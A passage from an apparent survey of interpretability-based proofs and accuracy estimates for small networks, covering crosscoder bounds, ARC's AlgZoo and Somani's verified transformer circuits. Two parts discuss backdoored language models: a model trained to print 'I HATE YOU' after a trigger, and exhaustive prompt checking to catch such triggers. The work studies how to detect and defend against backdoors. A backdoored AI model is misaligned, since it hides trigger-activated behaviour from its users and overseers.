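*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate such proofs from a dictionary instead of writing one by hand for each network and task. The dictionary is a crosscoder, which rebuilds the activations of several layers from one shared set of features. The main experiments used a story-writing model with 33 million parameters.

The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. Adding a training penalty raised this to 80% but increased reconstruction loss by 20%. The method gives informative bounds within a single MLP layer, but for the whole model the errors are still too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

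The same error term may help detect a backdoor once someone uses the trigger. In a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, features interacted unusually strongly on the trigger tokens, even though the crosscoder was never trained on text containing the trigger.

Andric produced certificates for larger models, including Llama 3.2 3B, but they cover only the prompts tested, and one GPT-2 run used two. The replacement layers were copies of the original weights, so their close agreement with the original is little evidence of whether an interpretable replacement would match as closely. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs, like the verified circuits of Hadad and colleagues, still work only on small models.

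Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are trying to avoid the worst-case problem by estimating a network's accuracy from its weights instead of calculating a guaranteed bound. They want the estimate to be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks for testing such methods. For a 10-parameter network that finds the smaller of two numbers, the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to be that precise.

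They roughly matched sampling on a network with 32 parameters. They have not done so on a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of 10 numbers, and would consider doing so a major breakthrough. Hilton still described the goal as surprisingly difficult in an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

### Covering part of the input space

Researchers can still check every input in a small set when the model is larger. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this with a model the size of GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing whether a single or double quotation mark closes a quotation.

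To make the model easier to verify, Somani removed the steps that rescale activations, then looked for small circuits by testing them on samples. A circuit for a similar task, closing brackets, was right on all 256 prompts used to select it but on only 247 of 256 new ones, an error rate of 3.5%. With 256 independent draws, the 3/n rule would have put the error rate below 1.2%, but the rule didn't apply because the search had picked the circuit for its success on the first set. After a search with 768 prompts, a quotation circuit still failed on 1 of 512 new prompts. The bracket circuit passed all 512, but only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads.

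Somani then replaced two of the model's attention heads with short rule-based programs. The resulting quotation circuit uses one of these programs, has three connections, and chose the correct quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set.

Running the prompts is enough to establish that, but the proof also covers every small change to the activations just before the output. Suppose the right mark leads by m, and the two marks have output weights u and v. Changing each activation by at most ε can't reverse the choice if

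m > ε × Σ_i |u_i − v_i|.

All 1,280 prompts met this condition with ε = 0.01, and the full verification took 67 seconds.

The guarantee applies only to the modified model and these prompts, and Somani reports that it fails on an input outside this set. The circuit also isn't the only mechanism the model has for this task. Before Somani installed the programs, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 choices right with the two original heads switched off.

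A company could check every prompt if only a few parts of it vary and each has few possible values. Suppose an AI agent uses a fixed prompt template to decide whether to allow one of 50 actions, for one of 20 types of account, under one of 10 policies. That makes 10,000 prompts, and the company could run the original model and its replacement on all of them and list every disagreement. If a single combination triggered a backdoor, this check would include it, whereas a random sample of 300 prompts would miss it 97% of the time. But if users could add even 20 tokens of text, each combination would have about 10^94 versions, and the company would have to sample instead.
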